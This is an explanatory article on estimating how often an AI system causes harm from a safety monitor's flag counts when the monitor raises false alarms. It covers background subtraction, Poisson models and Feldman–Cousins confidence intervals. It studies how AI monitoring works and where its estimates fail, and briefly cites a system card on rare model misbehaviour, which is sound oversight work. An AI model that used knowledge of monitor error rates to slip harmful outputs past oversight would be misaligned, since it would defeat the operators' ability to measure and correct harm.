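# Estimating how often an AI system causes harm when its monitor also raises false alarms

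## What a count of monitor flags contains

In AI safety, a monitor is a program that checks an AI system's outputs and classes each one as harmful or harmless. It may be a small classifier or a second large language model (LLM) with instructions about what to look for. Companies run monitors because their systems produce far more text than people could read. An operator can block an output that the monitor classes as harmful. The operator can also count these outputs to estimate how often the system causes harm, but the monitor's mistakes can make that estimate wrong.

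A flag means that the monitor has classified an output as harmful. The monitor can err by flagging a harmless output, which is a false alarm, or by passing a harmful one, which is a miss. The false-alarm rate, f, also called the false-positive rate or one minus specificity, is the probability that the monitor flags a harmless output. The detection rate, t, also called sensitivity, recall or the true-positive rate, is the probability that it flags a harmful one. The operator wants to know the true harm rate, π, which is the fraction of outputs that are harmful.

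As a running example, suppose a monitor checks 10,000 outputs, with a false-alarm rate of 3 in 10,000 (f = 0.0003) and a detection rate of 80% (t = 0.8). A false-alarm rate this low is realistic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a safeguard on Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 5 in 10,000 harmless queries during a month of deployment.

The harm rate in the example is unknown, but it helps to pick a value and see what follows. If 5 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful, the monitor will on average sort them like this:

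| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Harmless outputs | 3.0 | 9,992.0 | 9,995 |
| All outputs | 7.0 | 9,993.0 | 10,000 |

The operator sees only the bottom row. Of the 7 expected flags, 3 are false alarms, even though the monitor flags fewer than 1 in 3,000 harmless outputs. There are so many harmless outputs that this error rate produces almost as many flags as the real harms do.

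### Splitting the expected count

The split in the table holds for any harm rate. Let N be the number of outputs. Then Nπ of them are harmful and the monitor flags each with probability t, while N(1 − π) are harmless and it flags each with probability f. So

expected flags = Nπt + N(1 − π)f

Multiplying out the second term gives

expected flags = Nπt + Nf − Nπf

and collecting the terms that contain π gives

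expected flags = Nf + Nπ(t − f).

The first part, Nf, is the background, b, which is the number of flags to expect if no output were harmful. Here it is 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3. The second part, Nπ(t − f), is the signal, μ, which is the expected number of flags above the background. It contains t − f rather than t because each harmful output replaces a harmless one that already had a small chance of being flagged. Each harmful output therefore adds 0.7997 to the expected number of flags, and 5 of them add just under 4.

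Since π cannot be negative, μ cannot be negative either, provided that t is at least f. This condition is mild, because a monitor that violated it would flag harmless outputs at a higher rate than harmful ones, and would raise fewer flags as harm became more common.

People who measure other things with imperfect classifiers use the same equation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies it at Pinterest, where an LLM labels a daily sample of what users saw. In the paper's example, 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller's false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, so about half of the positives are false. If the labeller catches 90%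 of violations, the measured rate is 90% too high. Misses matter much less at such low rates, because they can only remove a share of a small number. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, and Dobi and colleagues suggest correcting it once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, with 5 harmful outputs, the false-alarm rate is more than four tenths of the measured rate.

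The equation also shows why it matters what a published error rate measures. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the Anthropic safeguard, gives the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on production traffic, which would include any harmful queries that the safeguard correctly refused. On that reading, 0.05% is the whole flagged share, f + π(t − f), and f could be lower.

### Why rare flags follow a Poisson distribution

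These figures are averages. A single batch of 10,000 harmless outputs may yield 1 flag or 6, so an operator who wants to draw conclusions from one count needs to know how likely each count is.

If the monitor flags each output with the same probability p, and a flag on one output makes a flag on another neither more nor less likely, the number of flags n follows a binomial distribution:

P(n) = [N! / (n!(N − n)!)] × pⁿ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁿ

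When N is large and p is small, this becomes much simpler. The factor N!/(N − n)! is the product N(N − 1)(N − 2)… with n terms, and for small n that is very nearly Nⁿ. Together with pⁿ it makes (Np)ⁿ. The last factor, (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, is very nearly e^(−Np). Writing λ for the expected count Np leaves the Poisson distribution:

P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

The Poisson distribution depends on N and p only through their product, so ten thousand outputs with a false-alarm rate of 3 in 10,000 produce almost exactly the same distribution of false alarms as a million outputs with a rate of 3 in a million. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a background of 3 flags has a standard deviation of about 1.7, which is large when the signal may be only 4 flags.

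The Poisson approximation is very accurate here. Its error is the largest gap between the probabilities that the true distribution and the Poisson distribution assign to any set of counts. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) presents Le Cam's 1960 theorem that, for independent events, this error is at most the sum of their squared probabilities. With no harmful outputs, the bound is 10,000 × 0.0003² = 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points. A later bound by Barbour and Hall, given in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective of the Poisson Approximation via the Chen-Stein Method* (2012), lowers that to about 0.0003.

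The Poisson formula still works when the batch contains harmful outputs, if the 10,000 outputs are a random sample from a much larger stream and π is the harm rate of that stream. The monitor flags a harmful output with probability 0.8, so a flag is not a rare event for an output known to be harmful. But before anyone knows which outputs are harmful, each has the same small chance of being flagged, f + π(t − f), which is about 7 in 10,000 when π is 5 in 10,000. If π instead meant the harmful share of one fixed batch, the count would vary less than the Poisson formula implies, because the number of harmful outputs would be fixed.

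The model for the count is therefore

n ~ Poisson(μ + b),

which reads: n follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the signal plus the background.

### Subtracting the background

The obvious way to estimate the harm rate is to subtract the background b from the count n and divide by N(t − f), which is 7,997 in the example. Seven flags give 4/7,997, or about 5 harms per 10,000. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, applies it to its classifier's results. If f and t are known, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true rate over many samples.

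The estimate from a single sample can be negative, which is impossible for a true harm rate. For example, one flag gives (1 − 3)/7,997, or minus 2.5 harms per 10,000. The table lists the possible counts, the estimate from each, and the probability of each count under two harm rates.

| Flags | Estimated harms per 10,000 | Probability if no output is harmful | Probability if π is 5 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
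| 0 | −3.75 | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | −2.50 | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| 2 | −1.25 | 22.4% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 22.4% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 2.50 | 10.1% | 12.8% |
| 6 | 3.75 | 5.0% | 14.9% |
| 7 | 5.00 | 2.2% | 14.9% |
| 8 or more | 6.25 or more | 1.2% | 40.1% |

Any count below 3 produces an impossible, negative estimate. When no output is harmful, this happens with probability 5.0% + 14.9% + 22.4%, or about 42%. Even at 5 harms per 10,000, it would happen about 3% of the time.

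A common remedy is to replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, does this whenever the flagged share falls below the false-alarm rate. This biases the estimate upward, because the low estimates no longer offset the high ones. With no harmful outputs, the clipped estimate in the running example averages 0.84 harms per 10,000. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a standard reference for physicists, recommends reporting enough information to combine a result with others, which often means reporting an unbiased estimate even when its value is physically impossible. This helps anyone pooling many samples, but not an operator who has to make a decision from one sample with 1 flag and needs to know which harm rates remain plausible.

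### Confidence intervals, coverage and calibration

A confidence interval gives a range for an unknown quantity. A fixed procedure turns any count into the lower and upper bounds of that range, at a stated confidence level such as 90%.

Coverage is how often, over repeated samples, a procedure's intervals contain the true value. If an operator drew 1,000 separate samples of 10,000 outputs from the same stream and computed a 90% interval from each, the intervals would vary with the counts while the harm rate stayed fixed, and around 900 or more of them should contain that rate. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a work on validating AI methods in physics, describes coverage in its glossary as a property of the procedure, not of any single interval. A computed interval either contains the true rate or doesn't, and the 90% is not the probability that it does.

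The promised coverage also has to hold at every possible harm rate, since nobody knows the true one. *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches and a degeneracy index* (Pagano, 2026) distinguishes this pointwise coverage from coverage averaged over a range of values. A method could average 90% coverage and still fail badly at harm rates close to zero, where the operator of a fairly safe system would rely on it.

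Because flag counts are whole numbers, an interval's coverage can't be exactly 90% at every mean. With a mean of 3, the probability of 4 or fewer flags is 81.5%, and the probability of 5 or fewer is 91.6%. When statisticians can't match the stated level exactly, they conventionally choose coverage above it. An interval is therefore calibrated if its coverage equals its stated confidence level, or exceeds it only because counts are whole numbers. (Machine-learning researchers also call a model calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, which is a different property.) Coverage below the stated level is the more serious fault, but extra coverage is not an advantage, since the range from 0 to 100% always contains the true harm rate and is useless.

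### The same sum in a particle detector

Particle physicists have faced this problem for decades. Their detectors also record ordinary events that resemble the rare ones they are looking for, so they have to infer the rate of rare events, which cannot be negative, from a small count that may include both.

*Measurement of the branching ratio of the K⁺→π⁺νν̄ decay* (NA62 Collaboration, 2026) reports a search at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, for a decay that theory predicts for roughly one in 12 billion kaons, a kind of short-lived particle. Among about 5.93 trillion kaon decays in 2023 and 2024, the team found 33 candidates and expected 12.0 of them to be background. Each kaon decay corresponds to an output, each candidate to a flag, and the share of kaons that decay in this way to the true harm rate. The detection rate is about 4.6%, far lower than the monitor's. It is the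 product of the experiment's signal acceptance, 7.4%, and its trigger and veto efficiencies. Subtracting the background and correcting for the detection rate, as for the monitor, gives 7.7 such decays per 100 billion kaon decays. The collaboration's full analysis, which fits six momentum ranges separately, gives 7.2.

NA62 had a clear excess over its background. For counts close to or below the background, many physicists use the method from Feldman and Cousins's 1998 paper, *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*. The method starts from the model above, a Poisson count with mean μ + b, and the paper's worked example has a background of 3, the same as the monitor's. Its intervals never fall below zero, are never empty, and have at least their stated coverage for every non-negative signal.

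That guarantee depends on the model being right, and Pagano shows how it can fail without any sign in the data. If an experiment detects a smaller share of real events than its analysts believe, the counts still follow a Poisson distribution, but one for a weaker signal, and the interval can miss the true value. A monitor's operator can make the same error. The operator may also have only an estimate of the false-alarm rate, from a limited set of labelled outputs, and near-identical outputs may trigger flags in clusters. Does the physicists' interval stay calibrated when the counted events are monitor flags?

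## Why standard confidence intervals fail near zero

Standard confidence intervals computed from flag counts can keep their stated coverage, but when there are few flags, an interval may contain no possible harm rate. Coverage also drops below the stated level if the operator chooses which type of interval to report after seeing the count. Both problems come from how the intervals are constructed.

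### Neyman's construction

Jerzy Neyman published the standard method for constructing confidence intervals in 1937. For each possible signal μ, the operator first chooses an acceptance region, a set of counts whose total probability is at least 90% if μ is the true signal. After counting the flags, the operator forms the 90% confidence interval from every signal whose acceptance region contains the observed count.

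A signal of 4, for example, corresponds to 5 harms per 10,000 outputs. With the background of 3, the count has a mean of 7. One possible acceptance region is "4 or more flags", because 3 or fewer would occur only 8.2% of the time. An operator would therefore include a signal of 4 in the interval after seeing 6 flags, but not after seeing 3. A computer can repeat this check for a fine grid of other signals.

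If the true signal is 4, the interval contains it exactly when the count falls in the acceptance region for 4, so the coverage is 91.8%. The same argument works for every other signal, so the operator doesn't need to know which one is true. The Particle Data Group equivalently describes the method as testing every possible signal against the data and keeping those that the test doesn't reject.

Neyman's construction leaves open which counts go into each region, and there are two common choices:

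- For an **upper limit**, the operator leaves out only low counts, as many as possible without their total probability exceeding 10%. The interval then runs from zero up to the limit.
- For a **central interval**, the operator leaves out low counts with a total probability of at most 5%, and high counts with a total probability of at most 5%. For a signal of 4, the region is 3 to 12 flags, which has a probability of 94.3%.

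In practice nobody has to draw up all the regions for an upper limit. It is enough to find the mean λ at which a count as low as the observed one, n, has a probability of exactly 10%:

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(n) = 0.10, where P(k) is the Poisson probability of k flags.

With no flags, this reduces to e^(−λ) = 0.10, so λ is 2.30.

### Exact bounds and the judge's mistakes

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson worked out the corresponding bound for the binomial distribution in 1934. If n of N outputs are harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the rate at which the probability of n or fewer harmful outputs is exactly 5%. Statisticians call this bound exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for rare events.

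The bound is especially simple when there are no harmful outputs. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ᴺ, and setting it to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. This is the "rule of three". Medical researchers use it when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but cautions that finding no events doesn't show that a treatment is safe, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 90%, the 3 becomes 2.3.

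In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies these bounds to AI safety and calculates that a model with no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, has a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on its harm rate. This limit is useful for common harms but weak for rare ones, because a model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Kaur defines the harm rate relative to a fixed scoring rule, so a stricter judge raises the harm rate rather than the error. The bound therefore does not account for false alarms.

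In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a model answers a particular prompt harmfully. In one experiment, their two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to about 26%. With a 2.5% chance of error allowed on each side, that is roughly the interval 12 responses would give if all were harmless. To get a lower bound above zero, they search for harmful continuations and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them.

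Nazeri and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the judge, which they call a "safety oracle", because they define harm as whatever it labels harmful. In one experiment, the prompt asks for Python packages for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the oracle checks the response for the names of three tools. If a response warns that such hacking is illegal and then names Scapy, a general-purpose tool for handling network traffic, the oracle still labels it harmful. Many readers would call that a false alarm, but the method cannot correct for it.

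In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests for concluding that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than some threshold. They find that several widely cited evaluations lack the statistical power to support their negative results. Their analysis starts from the number of successes in a set of independent trials, with no separate term for a grader's mistakes.

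*Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for the judge's mistakes. It estimates the judge's detection and false-alarm rates from a calibration set of outputs with trusted labels, then uses those rates to set the highest measured failure rate at which a model still passes the test.

Ignoring false alarms affects the two ends of an interval differently. An upper bound becomes too high, which is wasteful but safe. Suppose the monitor in the running example raises 7 flags. The 90% upper bound on the expected number of flags is 11.8, and dividing by the detection rate of 0.8 gives 14.7 harms per 10,000. Subtracting the 3 expected false alarms first would lower this to 11.0. (Misses have the opposite effect, so an operator who also skipped the division by 0.8 could report a bound that is too low.)

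A lower bound that ignores false alarms can be far too high. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is above zero whenever the monitor flags at least one output. With a background of 3 expected false alarms per batch, the monitor would flag at least one output in 95% of batches even if the system never caused harm, and each time the operator would conclude that some outputs were harmful. Getting a valid lower bound, or a tighter upper one, requires accounting for the background.

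### Subtracting the background can leave an empty interval

The standard method is to find the limits on the expected number of flags, μ + b, and subtract b. The limits in the table are the Particle Data Group's limits for a Poisson count, minus the background of 3, then divided by 0.7997 to convert the signal into harms per 10,000 outputs.

| Flags | 90% upper limit on expected flags | After subtracting 3 | Upper limit, harms per 10,000 | Central 90% interval, harms per 10,000 |
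|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | −0.70 | Empty | Empty |
| 1 | 3.89 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 0 to 2.2 |
| 2 | 5.32 | 2.32 | 2.9 | 0 to 4.1 |
| 3 | 6.68 | 3.68 | 4.6 | 0 to 5.9 |
| 5 | 9.27 | 6.27 | 7.8 | 0 to 9.4 |
| 7 | 11.77 | 8.77 | 11.0 | 0.4 to 12.7 |
| 10 | 15.41 | 12.41 | 15.5 | 3.0 to 17.5 |

When false alarms alone should average 3 flags and the monitor raises none, the upper limit on the signal is −0.70. Since the signal can't be negative, the interval contains no possible harm rate, not even zero. The central interval is also empty, because its upper limit on the expected number of flags is 2.996, just below the 3 expected from false alarms alone.

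The confidence interval for 0 flags is empty because no acceptance region contains that count. If no output is harmful, the probability of 0 flags is 5.0%, so the upper-limit method excludes 0 from the region for zero signal. Any harm would make 0 flags even less likely, so the regions for larger signals exclude it too.

A procedure can produce empty intervals and still have correct coverage. A 90% procedure may miss the true value in up to 10% of batches, and an empty interval is one of those misses. For a system that never causes harm, the upper-limit method misses only when the count is 0, so its coverage is 95%, above the promised 90%. With a background of 3.9, counts of 0 and 1 would both give empty intervals, and the operator of a harmless system would get one in 9.9% of batches, still within the 10% allowed.

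The operator has only one batch. Someone with a 90% interval usually can't tell whether it misses the true value, but an empty interval certainly does. Feldman and Cousins point out that a physicist could publish the empty interval anyway without spoiling the method's coverage, but add that this is "not very comforting". An empty interval also doesn't help an operator decide whether a system is safe enough to keep running.

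A count of 0 is weak evidence that the harm rate is exactly zero. It has a probability of 5.0% if no output is harmful and 2.2% if the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, so it favours the first possibility by a factor of only about two.

Raising the confidence level would also appear to remove the problem. At 99%, the upper limit on the expected number of flags is 4.61, which leaves a limit of 2.0 harms per 10,000. The same batch therefore rules out every possible harm rate at 90% confidence but allows a range of them at 99%. Feldman and Cousins attribute this to confusing the question of whether the data fit the model at all with the question of which signals fit best if they do. An empty interval amounts to a failed test of the model, and with standard intervals the confidence level also determines how strict that test is.

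An operator may well want to test the model, because a count of 0 could mean that the false-alarm rate is lower than 3 in 10,000 or that the monitor has stopped working. But the operator should be able to choose the strictness of that test and the confidence level of the interval separately.

Nearly empty intervals can mislead too. One flag gives an upper limit of 1.1 harms per 10,000, and three flags give 4.6. With one flag, the monitor probably just raised fewer false alarms than usual. It was no more accurate than with three, but a reader who sees only the limit could mistake this luck for a precise measurement.

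### Choosing the type of interval after seeing the count

The second problem affects people who use both standard intervals. Feldman and Cousins illustrate it with an imaginary Physicist X, who measures a quantity μ that can't be negative. The measurement x follows a normal distribution around μ with a standard deviation of 1. Physicist X thinks it sensible to report an upper limit when the measurement is small and a two-sided interval when there is clear evidence of a signal:

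- If x is less than 3, Physicist X reports the standard 90% upper limit, x + 1.28, and treats any negative x as zero.
- If x is 3 or more, Physicist X reports the standard 90% central interval, from x − 1.64 to x + 1.64.

Now suppose the true value is 2. The reported upper limit is below 2 when x is below 0.72, which happens 10% of the time. The central interval starts above 2 when x is above 3.64, which happens 5% of the time. The intervals therefore miss the true value 15% of the time, so their coverage is 85%.

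Used alone, either standard method would miss the true value only 10% of the time. The upper limit's misses all occur at low measurements, while the central interval's are split evenly, with 5% at low measurements and 5% at high ones. Physicist X switches between the two methods, which Feldman and Cousins call "flip-flopping", and so gets the upper limit's 10% at low measurements plus the central interval's 5% at high ones. The total miss rate is 15%, so coverage is 85% for every true value between 1.36 and 4.28.

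A safety team could easily do the same, reporting an upper bound on the harm rate when its monitor raises few flags and an estimated rate with error bars when it raises many. Reports on AI systems already give such bounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes some rare kinds of misbehaviour as occurring in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". Reporting a bound is fine in itself, but coverage falls if the team would have reported a two-sided interval for a higher count and calculates each form as though it had always planned to use it.

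The size of the effect in the running example depends on where the team switches. Suppose it reports a 90% upper limit for 6 flags or fewer and a central 90% interval for 7 or more, since 7 is the lowest count at which the central interval excludes zero. If the true rate is 3 harms per 10,000, the expected number of flags is 5.4, and the table shows when the team goes wrong:

- With 0, 1 or 2 flags, the upper limit is below the true rate. This happens in 9.5% of batches.
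- With 10 or more flags, the central interval starts just above the true rate. This happens in 4.9% of batches.

The team's intervals therefore contain the true rate in only 85.6% of batches. They would have contained it in 90.5% of batches if the team had always reported an upper limit, and in 92.2% if it had always reported a central interval.

A simple check could miss this shortfall. If the team tested its procedure on outputs it knew to be harmless, its intervals would contain the true rate of zero in 91.7% of batches, and the procedure would seem to work. The shortfall appears only at harm rates above zero, so the team would have to simulate several such rates to find it.

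The team can restore the coverage by choosing the type of interval before it counts the flags, but both standard types have drawbacks. (Checking the count repeatedly and stopping at a convenient moment can also reduce coverage, and requires a different correction.) If the team always reports an upper limit, it can never show that the harm rate is above zero, however many flags the monitor raises. If it always reports a central interval, the interval is still empty when a batch has no flags. Feldman and Cousins avoid both problems by using a likelihood ratio to decide the order in which counts are added to each acceptance region, so that the count determines whether the interval starts at zero.

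## The Feldman-Cousins interval, step by step

Feldman and Cousins keep Neyman's construction but rank each count by its probability under the signal being tested, divided by its probability under the signal that fits that count best.

### Ranking the counts

To build the acceptance region for one assumed signal μ, with a known background b, the operator goes through the possible counts n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

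1. Find the best allowed signal for that count, μ_best = max(0, n − b). This is the count minus the background, with zero in place of any negative result.
2. Compute the ratio R = P(n | μ) / P(n | μ_best), where P(n | μ) is the Poisson probability of n flags when the mean is μ + b.
3. Add counts to the region in falling order of R, until their total probability under μ reaches the confidence level, such as 90%.

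Statisticians call P(n | μ) the likelihood of the signal μ when they hold the count fixed and vary the signal, so R is a likelihood ratio. The factorials in the two Poisson probabilities cancel, which leaves

R = [(μ + b) / (μ_best + b)]ⁿ × e^(μ_best − μ).

R can't exceed 1, because no allowed signal makes the count more likely than μ_best does.

Feldman and Cousins work through the case of a background of 3 and a signal of 0.5. In the running example, that signal is about 0.6 harms per 10,000 outputs. The table gives their figures in order of rank, with a running total.

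| Flags | Probability if μ = 0.5 | Best allowed signal | Probability under best signal | R | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.9% | 1 | 19.5% | 0.966 | 18.9% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0 | 22.4% | 0.963 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0 | 22.4% | 0.826 | 59.0% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 2 | 17.5% | 0.753 | 72.2% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 0 | 14.9% | 0.708 | 82.7% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 0 | 5.0% | 0.607 | 85.8% |
| 6 | 7.7% | 3 | 16.1% | 0.480 | 93.5% |
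| 7 | 3.9% | 4 | 14.9% | 0.259 | Not needed |

The first six counts have a total probability of 85.8%, which is too little. Including the next count, 6 flags, brings the total to 93.5%, so the acceptance region for a signal of 0.5 is 0 to 6 flags.

The row for 0 flags shows the effect of ranking counts by the ratio. With a signal of 0.5, a count of 0 has a probability of only 3.0%, less than half that of 6 flags. But no allowed signal gives 0 flags a probability above 5.0%, whereas a signal of 3 would give 6 flags a probability of 16.1%. A count of 0 is therefore weaker evidence against a signal of 0.5 than a count of 6 is, so the method adds 0 to the region before 6. Both standard methods leave 0 out of their regions for this signal, which are 1 or more flags for an upper limit and 1 to 7 flags for a central interval.

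(The count that carries the total past 90% has to go into the region. *A Comparison of Limit Setting Methods for the On-Off Problem* (2015) gives a formula that stops one count earlier. Here that would leave out 6 flags and produce a region with a probability of only 85.8%.)

### Why the ratio prevents empty intervals

Crow and Gardner ranked counts by probability alone in 1959 to make acceptance regions as short as possible. With a background of 3, their method would still give an empty interval for 0 flags. If no output is harmful, the probability of 6 flags is 5.04% and the probability of 0 flags is 4.98%. The counts from 1 to 5 total 86.6%, so adding 6 next would bring the total to 91.7% and complete the region without 0. The regions for larger signals would also exclude 0.

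*Neyman & Feldman-Cousins intervals for a simple problem with an unphysical region* explains the reasoning behind the ratio. A low likelihood is normally a reason to reject a value. But if even the best allowed value has a low likelihood, the data are unusual, which is no reason to prefer one value over another.

The ratio also guarantees that every count has a non-empty interval. For any count n, R reaches its maximum of 1 when the signal under test is μ_best. So n is among the first counts to enter the acceptance region for μ_best, and the interval for n must contain μ_best. Several counts can tie for the top rank when the signal is zero. With a background of 3, the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 all have R = 1, but their total probability of 64.7% is below the required coverage, so the acceptance region includes all four.

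The value μ_best corresponds to the clipped estimate from the first section. Here it is only the reference for the ratio, and the operator reports a range around it.

Statisticians already knew this ranking from hypothesis testing, where a likelihood-ratio test rejects an assumed value when R is too low. In a note added in proof, Feldman and Cousins acknowledge that the theory of these tests implies the ranking, and say they knew of no earlier use of it to report scientific results.

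### Reading off the intervals

The operator repeats the ranking for each signal in a grid. Feldman and Cousins used a grid from 0 to 50 in steps of 0.005. As in any Neyman construction, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest signal whose region contains the observed count.

The interval for 6 flags shows how endpoints arise. For signals up to 0.15, the counts from 0 to 5 have a total probability of at least 90%, so the region is complete without 6. For slightly larger signals, their total falls just below 90%, so 6 is added. The region includes 6 until the signal reaches 8.47, when counts that low have become too unlikely. The 90% interval for 6 flags is therefore 0.15 to 8.47.

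The next table gives the intervals that Feldman and Cousins published for a background of 3. Dividing the signal by N(t − f) = 7,997 converts it to a harm rate.

| Flags | 90% interval for the signal | Harms per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.08 | 0 to 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 to 1.88 | 0 to 2.4 |
| 2 | 0 to 3.04 | 0 to 3.8 |
| 3 | 0 to 4.42 | 0 to 5.5 |
| 4 | 0 to 5.60 | 0 to 7.0 |
| 5 | 0 to 6.99 | 0 to 8.7 |
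| 6 | 0.15 to 8.47 | 0.2 to 10.6 |
| 7 | 0.89 to 9.53 | 1.1 to 11.9 |
| 8 | 1.51 to 10.99 | 1.9 to 13.7 |
| 9 | 1.88 to 12.30 | 2.4 to 15.4 |
| 10 | 2.63 to 13.50 | 3.3 to 16.9 |

An operator who sees 3 flags, the number expected from false alarms, can report that the harm rate is at most 5.5 per 10,000. An operator who sees 10 flags can report a rate between 3.3 and 16.9 per 10,000.

With no flags, the standard intervals were empty at 90% confidence, but the Feldman-Cousins interval runs from 0 to 1.4 harms per 10,000. It also exists at every other confidence level, with an upper end of 2.0 harms per 10,000 at 95% and 3.8 at 99%. An operator who wonders whether the monitor is working can test that separately by calculating how often a harmless system would produce so few flags. Feldman and Cousins print an interval in italics, as a warning, when that probability is below 1%.

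### How the upper bound becomes a two-sided interval

In the table, the intervals for 0 to 5 flags start at zero and the intervals for 6 or more do not. The acceptance region for a signal of zero determines where the change happens. The counts 0 to 3 rank first, with R = 1. Next come 4 flags (R = 0.860) and 5 flags (R = 0.575), which bring the total to 91.6% and complete the region. Any count from 0 to 5 is therefore compatible with a harmless system at this confidence level, and any higher count is not. (The text of the 1998 paper gives 4 as the highest count whose interval starts at zero, but its table has 5, which agrees with this calculation.)

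One set of regions produces every interval in the table, so the operator never switches methods and the flip-flopping problem disappears. When the true rate is 3 harms per 10,000, the Feldman-Cousins intervals for 2 to 9 flags contain it, which gives a coverage of 92.2%, compared with 85.6% for the team that switched methods.

*Comments on the Unified approach to the construction of Classical confidence intervals* (2007) correctly objects that the change from one kind of interval to the other is not special to likelihood ratios. The standard central intervals make this change too, at 7 flags. But unlike the Feldman-Cousins intervals, they are empty for 0 flags.

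The two methods otherwise give similar results. For 10 flags, the central interval runs from 3.0 to 17.5 harms per 10,000, slightly wider than the Feldman-Cousins interval. For 1 flag, it ends at 2.2, slightly lower than the Feldman-Cousins interval does. The standard upper limits differ more, at 4.6 for 3 flags and 7.8 for 5 flags, compared with 5.5 and 8.7 for Feldman-Cousins. An operator who will only ever want an upper limit gets a lower one from the standard method, but that method can produce an empty interval.

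The upper end of a Feldman-Cousins interval is therefore not a 90% upper limit in the usual sense. The Particle Data Group points out that the stated confidence applies to the whole interval, not to the probability that the upper end exceeds the true value. If the true signal is 3, for example, the upper end is too low only when the monitor raises 0 or 1 flags, which happens 1.7% of the time. A safety team that publishes only the upper end should describe it as the upper end of a 90% interval.

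The lower end also needs care. If no output is harmful, the monitor will still raise 6 or more flags in 8.4% of batches, and each time the interval will exclude zero. A company that checks a new batch every week would expect such an interval about four times a year from a system that never caused harm. Feldman and Cousins say that a 90% interval that excludes zero does not oblige anyone to claim a discovery.

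### Large counts

When the expected count is large, the Poisson distribution is close to a normal distribution, which makes the calculation easier to follow. For this case, Feldman and Cousins use Physicist X's measurement x, which is normally distributed with a non-negative mean μ and a standard deviation of 1.

The best allowed value is now max(0, x). If x is positive, the best value is x itself and

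R = e^(−(x − μ)²/2).

If x is negative, the best value is zero and

R = e^(xμ − μ²/2).

For each μ, the acceptance region runs between two measurements with equal R and contains exactly 90% of the probability. For μ = 0, every negative measurement has R = 1, so the region includes all of them and extends up to 1.28. The interval therefore starts at zero if x is below 1.28. When μ is 1.64 or more, the region is μ − 1.64 to μ + 1.64, the same as for a central interval.

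The resulting intervals move smoothly from one form to the other:

- A measurement of −1.8, for which the standard interval is empty, gives 0 to 0.45.
- A measurement of 0 gives 0 to 1.64.
- A measurement of 1.3 gives 0.02 to 2.94.
- A measurement of 3 gives 1.37 to 4.64, almost the same as the standard central interval.

For a measurement of 0, the upper end is the standard 95% upper limit, which is higher than the 90% limit of 1.28. Feldman and Cousins describe this looser limit as a necessary drawback of correcting the undercoverage from flip-flopping. When the true value is 2, the Feldman-Cousins intervals contain it exactly 90% of the time, compared with 85% for Physicist X's intervals.

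An operator with a large sample can use these results directly. Suppose the monitor checks a million outputs instead of 10,000, with the same error rates. The background is 300 flags and its standard deviation is √300, or about 17.3. The operator subtracts 300 from the count and divides by 17.3 to get x. Exactly 300 flags give x = 0 and an upper end of 1.64 standard deviations, which is 28 flags, or roughly 0.4 harms per 10,000. A batch of 10,000 outputs with 3 flags has the same flagged share, but its upper end is 5.5. The interval for the larger sample excludes zero once the monitor raises more than about 322 flags. (The standard deviation grows slightly as the signal grows, so these figures are approximate.)

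### Exact coverage

The coverage of these intervals can be calculated without simulating batches. Narsky's *Expected Coverage of Bayesian Confidence Intervals* gives the coverage at each true signal as the sum of the probabilities of all counts whose intervals contain that signal. The table applies this formula to the published intervals with a background of 3.

| True signal | Harms per 10,000 | Counts whose interval contains the signal | Coverage |
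|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 5 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 to 6 | 93.5% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0 to 7 | 94.9% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 to 9 | 92.8% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2 to 10 | 94.0% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3 to 11 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 12.5 | 8 to 19 | 90.3% |

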